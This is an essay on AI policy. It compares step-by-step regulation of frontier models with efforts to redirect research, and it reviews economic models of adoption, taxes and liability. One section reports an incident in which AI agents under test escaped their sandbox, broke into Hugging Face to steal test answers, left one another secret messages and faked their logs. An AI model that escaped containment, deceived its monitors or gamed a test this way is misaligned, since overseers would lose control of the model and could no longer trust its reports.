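# Incremental Regulation and Redirected Development as Responses to AI Risk

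## Two ways to reduce the risks of AI

Governments that want to reduce the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have two broad options. They can write rules for the AI systems that companies already build, and revise those rules as they gain experience. Or they can try to change what companies and researchers build, usually by paying for some lines of research and sometimes by requiring them. The two options overlap, and much of the debate is about how much weight to give each.

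Attacks on software are a convenient example because the risk already exists and both options apply to it. *I’ve never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes how Otto, a reporter with no coding experience, used two free AI models to find a critical flaw in six hours. The flaw was in a plugin for WordPress, a program for building websites, and more than 40,000 sites use the plugin. Otto reported the flaw, but a criminal with the same models could have kept it secret and used it.

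Repairing a software flaw also carries a risk, because the published repair, or patch, reveals where the flaw was. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reported on an AI tool designed to read patches and produce attacks from them. Anyone slow to install a patch is then worse off than before it came out. In October 2026, flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, led some operators in Europe and elsewhere to take their sites offline, according to EconoTimes' *AI Speeds Software Bug Discovery, Narrowing Defenders’ Patch Window* (2026).

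Under incremental regulation, a government would require developers to test, before release, how well their models find and exploit software flaws, and to report the results to a regulator. If the results were bad enough, the developer would have to restrict who may use the model. Under redirected development, the government would pay for tools that find and repair flaws before attackers reach them, and for the work of getting the repairs installed. Both approaches have gaps, since testing requirements do not bind developers outside the government's jurisdiction and repair tools do not help a website whose owner never updates it.

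Incremental regulation means rules that governments add and revise step by step to govern how companies build, test, sell or use existing kinds of AI. Redirected development means deliberately using money, rules or purchasing to change which technologies people research and build. "Incremental" describes the size of each step, not of the result. The political scientist Charles Lindblom, whose 1959 work underlies much thinking about gradual policy, accepted that small changes can have large cumulative effects, as Genus and Stirling point out in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

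### Why developers do too little on their own

Both approaches respond to the same weakness in markets. AI development produces what economists call externalities, both costs and benefits that fall on people other than those who make the decisions.

In a hypothetical case, releasing a model benefits its developer and customers by $50 million but leads to break-ins that cost website owners $80 million. Society is $30 million worse off, but the developer still gains, so it has no financial reason to hold the model back unless the law makes it pay for the break-ins.

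Safety research has the opposite problem, because much of its benefit goes to people other than the company that pays for it. Suppose a project costs 10 million dollars and would prevent 40 million of harm across the industry, of which only 5 million would have fallen on the company paying for it. The project is well worth doing, but the company would lose 5 million, while its competitors could read the published results for free. So companies tend to do too little of this work even when everyone agrees that it is valuable. Rules, taxes and liability (a legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened) address the harm companies don't pay for, and research funding addresses the benefits they don't receive. At least one economic model therefore supports combining a tax with a research subsidy.

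Timing makes this worse. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes a typical pattern in which the benefits of an innovation are concrete, immediate and private, while its harms are diffuse, delayed and collective. According to the article, environmental regulators therefore often act only after a product is in wide use, when companies and customers are already committed to keeping it.

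### Safety, defensive and substitute technologies

Redirecting research requires some idea of where to direct it. *Differential Technology Development*, a chapter by Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, distinguishes three kinds of technology that can make another technology less dangerous.

Safety technology changes a risky technology so that it does less harm. One example is permissive action links, the coded locks introduced on nuclear weapons in the 1960s. Sandberg notes that the military resented the locks, adopted them slowly, and may have set the codes to all zeros. Sandberg thinks safety features often fail in this way when engineers add them late.

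Defensive technology reduces the harm that a risky technology can do without changing that technology. Sandberg's main example is car safety, including seat belts and airbags, though one could object that features such as crumple zones change the car itself. Vaccines are a clearer example. Some laboratories make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them, and a vaccine against the whole class of pathogens would protect people if one of them escaped, without changing the experiments.

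A substitute technology gives the same benefit as a riskier one. Solar power, for example, can replace fossil fuels. Substitutes may be expensive at first, but support can help them become competitive much later. The price of solar modules has dropped by about 20% with each doubling of the total number shipped.

In the software example, a model trained to refuse requests for attacks contains safety technology. A program that finds and repairs flaws is defensive, and a coding assistant with no skill at breaking into systems would be a substitute for a more dangerous one. However, the labels depend partly on the user. Otto's use of two free models was defensive only because Otto reported the flaw.

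### How the idea of redirecting technology developed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed "differential technological development" in 2002, while writing about threats to human survival. He doubted that bans could hold, because a technology with large commercial potential would probably arrive whatever governments did. A single breach of a ban on something like a self-replicating weapon could also be fatal. But governments could still influence how fast different technologies arrived, and perhaps in what order. Bostrom therefore wanted them to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that vaccines and sensors, for instance, would be ready before biological weapons spread.

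Bostrom thought that regulation, even if imperfectly enforced, might be enough for ozone-destroying chemicals. He thought superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was worth having early because he expected it to help against other dangers, and because its own dangers would have to be faced eventually. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* applied the strategy of redirecting development to the risks of AI itself.

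Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, brought the idea into mainstream science policy. They called it "one lens" for finding policy options and wrote that it does not replace broader governance of innovation. The peer-reviewed version, Sandbrink et al. (2024), in *Risk-sensitive innovation*, renamed the approach but kept its substance. Sandbrink et al. argue that governments and funders should look at a whole portfolio of technologies, identify which ones reduce the risks of others, and change their relative timing. To do this, governments and funders must be able to foresee, or at least identify, a technology's effects, and to speed it up or slow it down. Sandbrink et al. conclude that both are "sometimes viable", and use low-emission energy as their model case.

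They also name both government research funding and technology regulation as places to use the approach. The two options overlap, because regulation can itself redirect development. If no existing product meets a standard, firms have to invent one that does. Rules can also redirect research by accident. Sandberg observes that bans on recreational drugs drastically reduced scientific research on those drugs, while production and use remained widespread. Researchers mostly work in the open and depend on grants and reputation, so a ban affects them more than it affects smugglers.

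Governments can also restrain research by withholding money. In 1996 the US Congress barred federal funding for research that creates, destroys or harms human embryos, though private laboratories continued the work and some states funded it themselves. A policy is therefore better classified by what it is meant to change than by whether it uses rules or funding. For example, a rule requiring developers to test existing models for hacking skill is incremental regulation, while a rule they could meet only with a new kind of model would be redirected development.

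### The Collingridge dilemma

Much of the disagreement between the two approaches stems from a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described in 1980. When a technology is new, governments could control it fairly easily, but they do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, in the wording that Genus and Stirling quote, "control has become costly and slow". In Collingridge's example, it would have been easy in 1908 to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution.

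Sandberg gives a sharper example of failed foresight. In the 1960s the Soviet scientist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Officials told him the work had no significant military or economic value, and the censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it in designing the stealth bomber.

The dilemma appears to favour incremental regulation. A government that cannot foresee a technology's effects will also struggle to decide which technologies to promote, but it can correct a rule as evidence arrives. Collingridge's own advice largely supports this approach. He preferred small, easily reversed decisions, and one of his tests was their "control cost", the cost of applying a remedy if a decision proves mistaken. Genus and Stirling draw on his work to warn governments against picking a winning technology and subsidising it.

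But he also wanted societies to keep several technical options open, and somebody has to pay for the options that the market would drop. He worried most about technologies with long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure, since these are the hardest to change later. The industry that produces frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, has most of those features, which is a reason to doubt that small corrections will stay cheap.

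*Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews about forty years of environmental and safety regulation in rich democracies and finds that the dilemma is real but far from absolute. Regulators did reduce pollution from cars, though they began only after millions of dirty cars were on the road. It helped that the harm came from familiar pollutants, which regulators could measure whatever the engine's design. In civil aviation and nuclear power, accidents are rare and hard to predict, but a limited number of competent operators could build several layers of protection into equipment and training.

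The same article lists the cases that have gone worse, including risks that depend heavily on how people respond to an innovation and capabilities that are diffuse and weakly defined. General-purpose AI fits both descriptions fairly well. Late regulation also works only if the damage is reversible, or at least does not arrive all at once.

An earlier draft of the Sandbrink group's paper, *Differential technology development* (2022), argues that redirection can still be useful after a harmful technology has spread widely. Solar power is the obvious example, since fossil fuels had a very long head start. Some risks are easier to foresee than others. Sandberg points out that physicists could anticipate the destructive power of nuclear weapons from the energy in nuclear reactions, long before anyone built a bomb, and that people could foresee the use of language models for scams from the abilities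 of earlier systems.

### The technology completion conjecture

The Collingridge dilemma concerns what governments can know, but they may also be limited in what they can prevent. Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, proposed in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), is that unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops, people will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". Funding decisions can speed up or delay a capability, but in the long run general progress makes even a neglected technology so easy to develop that a tiny effort is enough.

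It is a conjecture, and Bostrom gives two ways it could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach even with unlimited time. Or people might continue research but never develop a capability that they could have developed.

The history of bans partly supports it. Sandberg reviews many bans and finds none that was completely effective. The more successful ones tended to involve large, visible infrastructure, weak demand or a single point of enforcement. US export controls on encryption in the 1990s had none of these advantages and largely failed, because code is easy to copy and move. AI resembles both kinds of case, because training a frontier model takes large data centres that are hard to hide, but the finished model is a set of files.

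The conjecture appears to favour redirected development. If a dangerous capability is coming anyway, a government can still affect what arrives before it. Sandberg imagines a history in which people invented vaccines before they began long sea voyages, which could have spared the Americas their massive epidemics. Redirected development may also need fewer people to agree. Restraint needs near unanimity because one developer who misjudges the danger can release a harmful technology, whereas a protective technology may need only one willing funder.

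The conjecture still leaves room for rules. It concerns what people will be able to do, and Bostrom says explicitly that having a capability does not determine how people use it, or whether they use it at all. Laws on use could therefore matter a great deal even if every ban on development eventually failed. Those bans could also delay a technology for a long time, which may be long enough to develop a defence against it.

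Supporters of incremental regulation hold that governments should start by regulating existing AI systems, using rules they can enforce now and correct later. Supporters of redirected development hold that such rules let companies decide the direction of research. They want public money and legal requirements to favour safer kinds of AI or, in the programme known as defensive acceleration, protection against the dangerous kinds. Others hold that each approach needs the other, and disagree mainly about how much of each to use.

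## How rules on existing AI systems work and what they have achieved

Any rule on AI needs a trigger that determines which companies it covers, a duty for those companies to meet, someone to check on them, a penalty, and a way to revise the rule later. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) is a good example because it was the first US law on frontier models, and a serious incident at OpenAI tested it within its first year.

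### The parts of SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. The total includes later training, so a model that took 8 × 10^25 operations to train and another 3 × 10^25 to refine qualifies. Most of the law's duties apply only to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

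A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Only listed kinds of incident count, such as expert help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. However, the developer chooses its own precautions and its own thresholds for deciding when a model has become that dangerous, so the state can punish it for violating its framework but can do little if the framework is too weak.

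By the time a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of how involved outside evaluators were. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally.

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring. Such deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

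The law is weakest at checking whether companies comply. The Office of Emergency Services collects reports and the Attorney General can sue, but no official routinely inspects the companies. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The law does help whistleblowers by forbidding developers to silence or punish employees who report serious dangers.

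The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, according to the law firm ZwillGen. An analysis by the California Legislature shows that late changes to the bill cut the maximum from $10 million. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold and a far smaller share for the largest developers, so bad publicity is probably the stronger deterrent.

The last part is revising the rules. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy of the law in AGORA's archive of AI legislation, requires the state's Department of Technology to review the main definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. But the department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would then have to pass. Earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General change the definitions directly, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

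### New York, the European Union and the White House

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, then signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Two important differences remain. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will be able to write detailed rules, as Pozza, Scott and White explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. This rulemaking power means New York can correct some mistakes without passing another law.

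The European Union's AI Act is stricter than either. Since 2 August 2025, companies that put new general-purpose models on the EU market have had to document them, publish a summary of the training data and adopt a copyright policy. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. The European Commission's AI Office can demand information, evaluate a model itself and, as a last resort, have it withdrawn. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

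The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, and models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing a different part of the Act, which covers high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Those rules would start as late as December 2027 instead of August 2026, or August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. The proposal did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

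On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) The accord has four layers: controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirements.

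The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

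It is also unclear who counts as an auditor. Avani Desai's firm, Schellman, sells such audits and so has an interest in strict standards for them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define independence or specify how to handle conflicts of interest. An audit firm could apparently help design a company's controls and then approve them. Still, the accord calls for an outside auditor, whereas SB 53 only requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors.

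| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main trigger | 10^26 operations; $500 million revenue for most duties | Close to California's | 10^25 operations for the stricter duties | Signature (six companies) |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | 72 hours | Without undue delay | None to a regulator |
| Who checks | Attorney General, after a tip or report | New state office and Attorney General | EU AI Office | Auditors whom the companies hire |
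| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | 3% of turnover or €15 million | None |
| Starting date | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | First deadlines December 2026 |

### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It had turned off some safeguards and confined the models to a sandbox, a computing environment without internet access. AI agents built on two of the models, one of them unreleased, escaped through a previously unknown flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, call this the first known autonomous cyber incident by systems not yet available to the public. About 700 agents joined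 the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. They left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.

This attack is close to what SB 53 was written for. The law's definition of catastrophic risk mentions cyberattacks without human oversight and models that evade control. But nobody was hurt, and the financial damage was small. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

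Deception was the only kind of incident that might have applied. Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, doubted that it did, partly because nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whether the agents had hidden their actions. The faked logs make deception much easier to show, but it would still be hard to prove that the incident demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena also criticize the law more broadly for requiring proof too early. A report is supposed to help the government find out whether an incident was dangerous, but under SB 53 somebody has to establish much of that before a report is due.

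As a result, the public learned about the attack from the companies. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own test five days later. OpenAI then allowed two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. Their investigation was useful, but OpenAI controlled its scope. It covered only events from 18 days in June and July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May, and the groups agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

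The gap in the law was partly deliberate. The late changes that lowered the fine also limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. Wiener is not a neutral judge of his own bill, but SB 1047 did require annual outside audits and a means of shutting models down.

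New York and Illinois have since copied California's weak definition of a critical safety incident word for word, so New York's shorter deadline would have made no difference in this case.

### Filings, enforcement and measured results

It is hard to find out how much companies report. *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, a web page of the state's emergency office, Cal OES, links to a portal for incident reports and summaries of internal risks but gives no figures. Both kinds of document are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office's yearly summaries of incidents do not begin until 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

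A watchdog, the Midas Project, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking the law. The first accusation, in February, was about a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed it and said the wording of its own framework was ambiguous (Nolan, 2026). Such disputes are likely when companies write the rules that bind them. In September, the group alleged that OpenAI had released new models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

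California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state does not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53 yet.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The European Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, too short a time to judge them.

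All of this concerns formal compliance. Nobody appears to have measured whether any of these rules has made a model less likely to cause harm. The closest evidence is a Fortune (2026) report that OpenAI paused some internal work on its model Astra after deciding that the model had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks. Safety frameworks are meant to lead to pauses like this, but the major developers had such frameworks before SB 53 required them, so the law may have had little to do with the pause.

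Having outsiders test the same safeguards before and after a rule takes effect would show more about whether the rule works than counting incidents would. Serious incidents are rare, and a rise in reports could mean more accidents or better detection. SB 53 does not require such tests.

### The argument of "AI as Normal Technology"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for this gradual approach in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products, and people adopting those products, and argue that adoption determines how fast the transformation happens. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electricity, because they had to change their layouts and how people worked.

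Narayanan and Kapoor think adoption is slowest where mistakes do the most harm. One of their examples is software meant to warn hospitals of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, and a warning based on that comes too late to be much use. Failures like this make hospitals and regulators cautious about later products.

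If change is this slow, governments have time to learn. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, which some formal models of when to regulate depend on. They prefer policies that reduce uncertainty, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection. They also want resilience, which is society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. They oppose attempts to confine powerful AI to a few trusted companies because a failure at one of them could affect everyone.

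SB 53 has a similar rationale. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, describes an "evidence dilemma" much like Collingridge's. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by making companies produce evidence that lawmakers can use in later laws. A first law, even a weak one, also creates offices, reporting channels and expertise, which a government cannot improvise in an emergency.

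The events of 2026 partly support this view. KQED, a public broadcaster, reported that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without help, days before OpenAI knew that its own test was responsible. This is an example of ordinary resilience. California's legislators held a hearing within three weeks of OpenAI's disclosure, and the company changed its position on the law. One could call the incident the kind of lesson that gradual regulation relies on, because nobody suffered lasting harm.

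Slow adoption offered no protection, because the model was unreleased and had no customers. The accident happened during the developer's own testing, where the most capable models are used first, sometimes with fewer safeguards. SB 53 also produced no evidence about the most informative incident of its first year. The argument that failures can teach lessons while doing little harm holds only if later failures are also small, and Anthropic and Meta have also had cases of models getting into outside systems without permission.

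### Regulating uses or models

Narayanan and Kapoor argue for putting most defences close to where harm occurs. A model that writes a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish marketing from fraud. An email filter is better placed to catch the fraud because it can check the sender, links and recipients. The same reasoning favours rules on uses, like the EU's rules for hiring software, over rules on models. The hospital or employer using a system knows the context, and researchers can keep building general tools without asking permission.

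The argument for regulating models is mostly practical. Only a few companies train frontier models, but millions of people and businesses use them, and many of these users will never install a good filter. A safeguard built into a model can protect all of its users until someone finds a way around it.

The Hugging Face attack strengthens this argument, since a rule on products and their users would not have applied to it. Arnold and Llerena want reporting laws to focus more on unreleased models. SB 53 does this to a small extent through its summaries of internal risk, but it sets no minimum standard for the assessments behind them, so a company that assesses its risks less carefully will have less to report.

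Rules on models also have a gap, because anyone can download an open model and modify it, which may remove the safeguards its developer added. Cyberattacks, at least, seem hard to address without both kinds of rule, which the EU AI Act already contains.

### Delay, ageing thresholds and product design

The most common objection to incremental rules is that law moves too slowly for AI. In 2024, members of Congress who opposed SB 1047 called the bill's concerns "hypothetical." Less than two years later, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the bill would have sped up state policy by roughly two years.

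Supporters of incremental regulation can reply that much of this delay was political, since California's governor vetoed a broader bill in 2024. Legislators can also shorten later delays by letting an agency revise a law's details, as New York has done. Arnold and Llerena recommend giving an agency this power over incident reporting rules, along with powers to investigate. Such revisions would not help with a danger that arrives all at once, but an agency could have used them to fix California's definition within months.

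Computing thresholds also become outdated as methods improve. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of ability every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take only 1.25 × 10^25 in three years. The later model would be just as capable but would fall outside California's definition, though it would still be above the EU's threshold.

Supporters of thresholds accept this, which is why SB 53 requires a yearly review. A threshold based on what a model can do would track the danger better, but a developer would know only after training whether the law applied. A developer can estimate the amount of computing before training, and outsiders have some chance of checking it. California's review is again weak because it ends in a recommendation.

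For redirected development, the most important objection to these rules is that they leave companies to choose what kind of AI to build. SB 53 requires a company to explain how it manages the risks of its chosen model, but not to consider whether a safer kind of model could do the same work. Competition still determines the direction of research, and the rules add paperwork and some precautions afterwards. The rules are also much milder than proposals to ban some kinds of AI or cap the speed of progress.

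Defenders of incremental regulation can answer that it can include design rules, such as the shutdown requirement in SB 1047. The EU's power to withdraw a model also gives developers a reason to think about safety earlier. Disclosure may lead customers and insurers to prefer safer designs, though there is little evidence yet that it has. SB 53 itself includes a small element of redirected development, a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute that would support safe and ethical AI research. Unlike the law's reporting duties, this provision takes effect only if the state funds it.

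## When to restrict a technology whose harm is uncertain

California's law mostly lets companies go ahead and requires them to report what goes wrong. A stricter government could hold a technology back until more was known about its harm, but people would lose the benefits in the meantime. Economists and computer scientists have built formal models of this choice. The models show which assumptions would justify which policy, but they don't measure how dangerous AI is. The four models below lead to different conclusions, largely because they make different assumptions about how people discover harm and whether the harm grows as the technology improves.

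### Waiting for evidence

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may be harmful, in which case a "disaster" reveals the harm at some unknown date. Some of the sectors using it by then cannot switch back and suffer lasting damage. In one of the paper's examples, schools might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after learning that they harm pupils' education.

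An imaginary planner, who cares about the whole of society, decides when each sector should switch. Each year without a disaster makes the planner a little more confident. In the main numerical example, the technology has a 20% chance of being harmful, and a disaster, if there is going to be one, takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 quiet years, the chance that the technology is harmful has fallen to about 8%. The planner switches a sector to the new technology when

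gain this year > chance of a disaster this year × chance of being stuck × lasting loss if stuck.

In a two-period example with invented numbers, translation companies and the electricity grid would each gain 10 per period from a new technology. There is a 20% chance that it is harmful, and everyone will find out at the end of the first period. If it is harmful, any sector already using it has a 50% chance of being unable to stop, which would mean a loss of 60 in translation and 160 in the grid.

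| | Adopt now | Wait one period |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 10 + 8 − 6 = 12 | 8 |
| Electricity grid | 10 + 8 − 16 = 2 | 8 |
| Translation, if the technology doubles in power | 10 + 16 − 12 = 14 | 16 |

An 80% chance of gaining 10 in the second period is an expected gain of 8, and a 10% chance of losing 60 is an expected loss of 6. Translation services should adopt the technology now, and adoption in the grid should wait. Adoption is therefore gradual, starting in the sectors with the least to lose and spreading to the others as confidence grows.

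The last row shows why faster progress can justify slower adoption. If the technology doubles in power before the second period, both its later benefits and its possible damage double. Waiting to use it in translation still gives up only the first period's gain of 10, but now avoids an expected loss of 12 instead of 6.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. The second figure is so high partly because 3.8% is close to the 4% rate at which they discount the future. At 3.8% growth, a lasting loss that grows with the technology counts for 500 times its first-year amount, compared with about 71 times at 2.6%. The 60-year figure is better read as an illustration than as a forecast.

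The result also depends on the damage being large. If a sector's damage would be less than its output with the new technology, faster growth speeds up the best adoption path. *Too fast to adjust* (2026) models society's limited capacity to adjust to AI and reaches a similar result. Once the gain from the technology passes a threshold, adopting it everywhere at once is at least as good as any slower pace. Adjustment costs in that model do not rise with the gain, so a large enough gain outweighs them.

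In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private firms adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. If the electricity company in the example had to pay only 60 of the 160, it would make the same calculation as the translation companies and adopt now. A tax of 10 on early use would correct this, because 10 is the expected damage the company ignores (10% of 100).

However, the right tax differs by sector, and a single tax cannot change the order in which sectors adopt the technology. This matters when the most harmful uses are also the most profitable, as disinformation might be for a social media platform. A government could instead use what Acemoglu and Lensman call a regulatory sandbox, which lets low-risk sectors adopt freely and bars high-risk ones until a set date. They prove that if firms in every sector ignore part of the damage, there is always at least one sandbox that is better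 than no regulation. They see the EU AI Act's stricter treatment of high-risk uses as a similar approach.

All of this assumes that evidence arrives at the same rate however few sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this as a simplification, arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. But if people learned about harm only through use, a government that kept the technology out of every sector would learn nothing by waiting.

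### Liability and the riskier line of research

*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) assumes that people learn about harm only through use. The model has two periods and two competing technologies, either of which might be harmful. Scientists work on whichever they expect to pay better, and firms use whichever suits them. Each research success makes a technology more valuable but leaves its harm unchanged. The regulator acts between the two periods, when use may already have revealed some harm.

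The regulator may have reason to keep directing research toward a technology that has proved harmful. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that A is worth 10 and causes 15 of harm, so nobody should use it. One more success would make it worth 20, for a net gain of 5. B does not work yet. A success would make it worth 10, but with a 40% chance of the same harm, so its expected net gain is only 4. Society would therefore gain more from a success on A, even though everyone knows that A is harmful. If B had only a 20% chance of being harmful, its expected net gain would be 7, and most of the research should go to B.

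Gans calls this doubling down. The additional research makes A useful enough to be worth the damage, but no safer. This works only because the damage stays fixed while the benefits grow. In an extension to the first version of the paper, Gans lets harm grow in proportion to a technology's quality, as Acemoglu and Lensman do, and the argument for doubling down no longer holds. Proportional harm seems the more realistic assumption for AI that finds software flaws, since greater skill helps attackers as well as defenders. Doubling down is therefore a weak argument for more research into making AI models more capable.

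Gans also compares four policies that a regulator could adopt after learning that A is harmful. A ban on research does worst, because firms can keep using the existing version. A ban on use prevents that and also ends research on A, since nobody could sell the results. A tax equal to the harm does at least as well as a ban on use, because firms will use A only if it becomes good enough to justify the damage. Liability does at least as well as the tax.

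Liability has an advantage over taxes because of its effect on B. Gans assumes that governments can tax only proven harm, because taxing a technology on suspicion would be politically difficult. B therefore goes untaxed, and too many firms use it. Under liability, firms that develop and use B know they will have to pay if it proves harmful, so they allow for the 40% risk without the government having to estimate it. This advantage depends mostly on the political limit on what governments can tax. If they could tax both technologies according to their expected harm, taxes could do just as well, at least under one standard assumption about how research effort produces results.

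Uncertainty about harm is a stronger argument against ex ante rules, which a company must meet before it builds or releases a product, than against other rules. If people discover harm only through use, a ban stops them from learning about it. *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* (Bryan and Teodoridis, 2024) argues that firms usually have too little incentive to innovate, and that overly strict AI rules make this worse and reduce experimentation.

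### When firms cannot pay or harm is permanent

Firms in Gans's model cannot pay more than the value the technology produced. If B is worth 10 and causes 15 of harm, they pay 10, so at a 40% risk of harm they expect to pay 4, while the expected harm is 6. That is still closer to the expected harm than the zero they would pay for B under a tax on A alone, so liability still does at least as well as the tax.

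The gap is much larger for catastrophes. If a company worth $100 billion has a model with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $100 billion. But the company can lose only what it has, so its expected payment is at most $1 billion, and liability would make it take account of at most 1% of the risk. Gans accepts that bans become more attractive if the harm would exceed the benefits of even the most advanced version of a technology.

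Irreversible harm causes a different problem. In Gans's model, firms can drop a harmful technology as soon as they learn about the harm, so trying it out for one period risks fairly little. If they could not drop it, they would learn about the harm too late to act on it. Gans leaves this case to future work, although the paper opens with examples of technologies that were hard to abandon. One is the light-water nuclear reactor, which companies developed for power stations after its use in submarines, even though an alternative was probably safer.

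Acemoglu and Lensman set aside taxes imposed after a disaster partly because a government's threat to collect them may not be credible. Once the disaster has happened, firms will already have stopped using the technology wherever they can, so the tax would no longer change which technology anyone uses. This objection applies less to ordinary liability, because courts also make firms pay in order to compensate victims.

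Liability therefore looks best suited to harms that are fairly common, can be traced to a company and are small enough for the company to pay for, such as losses from a faulty credit-scoring system. It works much less well for the catastrophic risks that SB 53 covers. For those risks, the argument for acting before harm occurs still holds despite Gans's results.

### How a weak rule can lower safety

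The models so far treat the maker of a technology as one decision-maker, or leave the maker out. AI products often involve at least two companies, a developer that trains a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for a use such as medical screening. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that regulating only one of these companies can make the product less safe.

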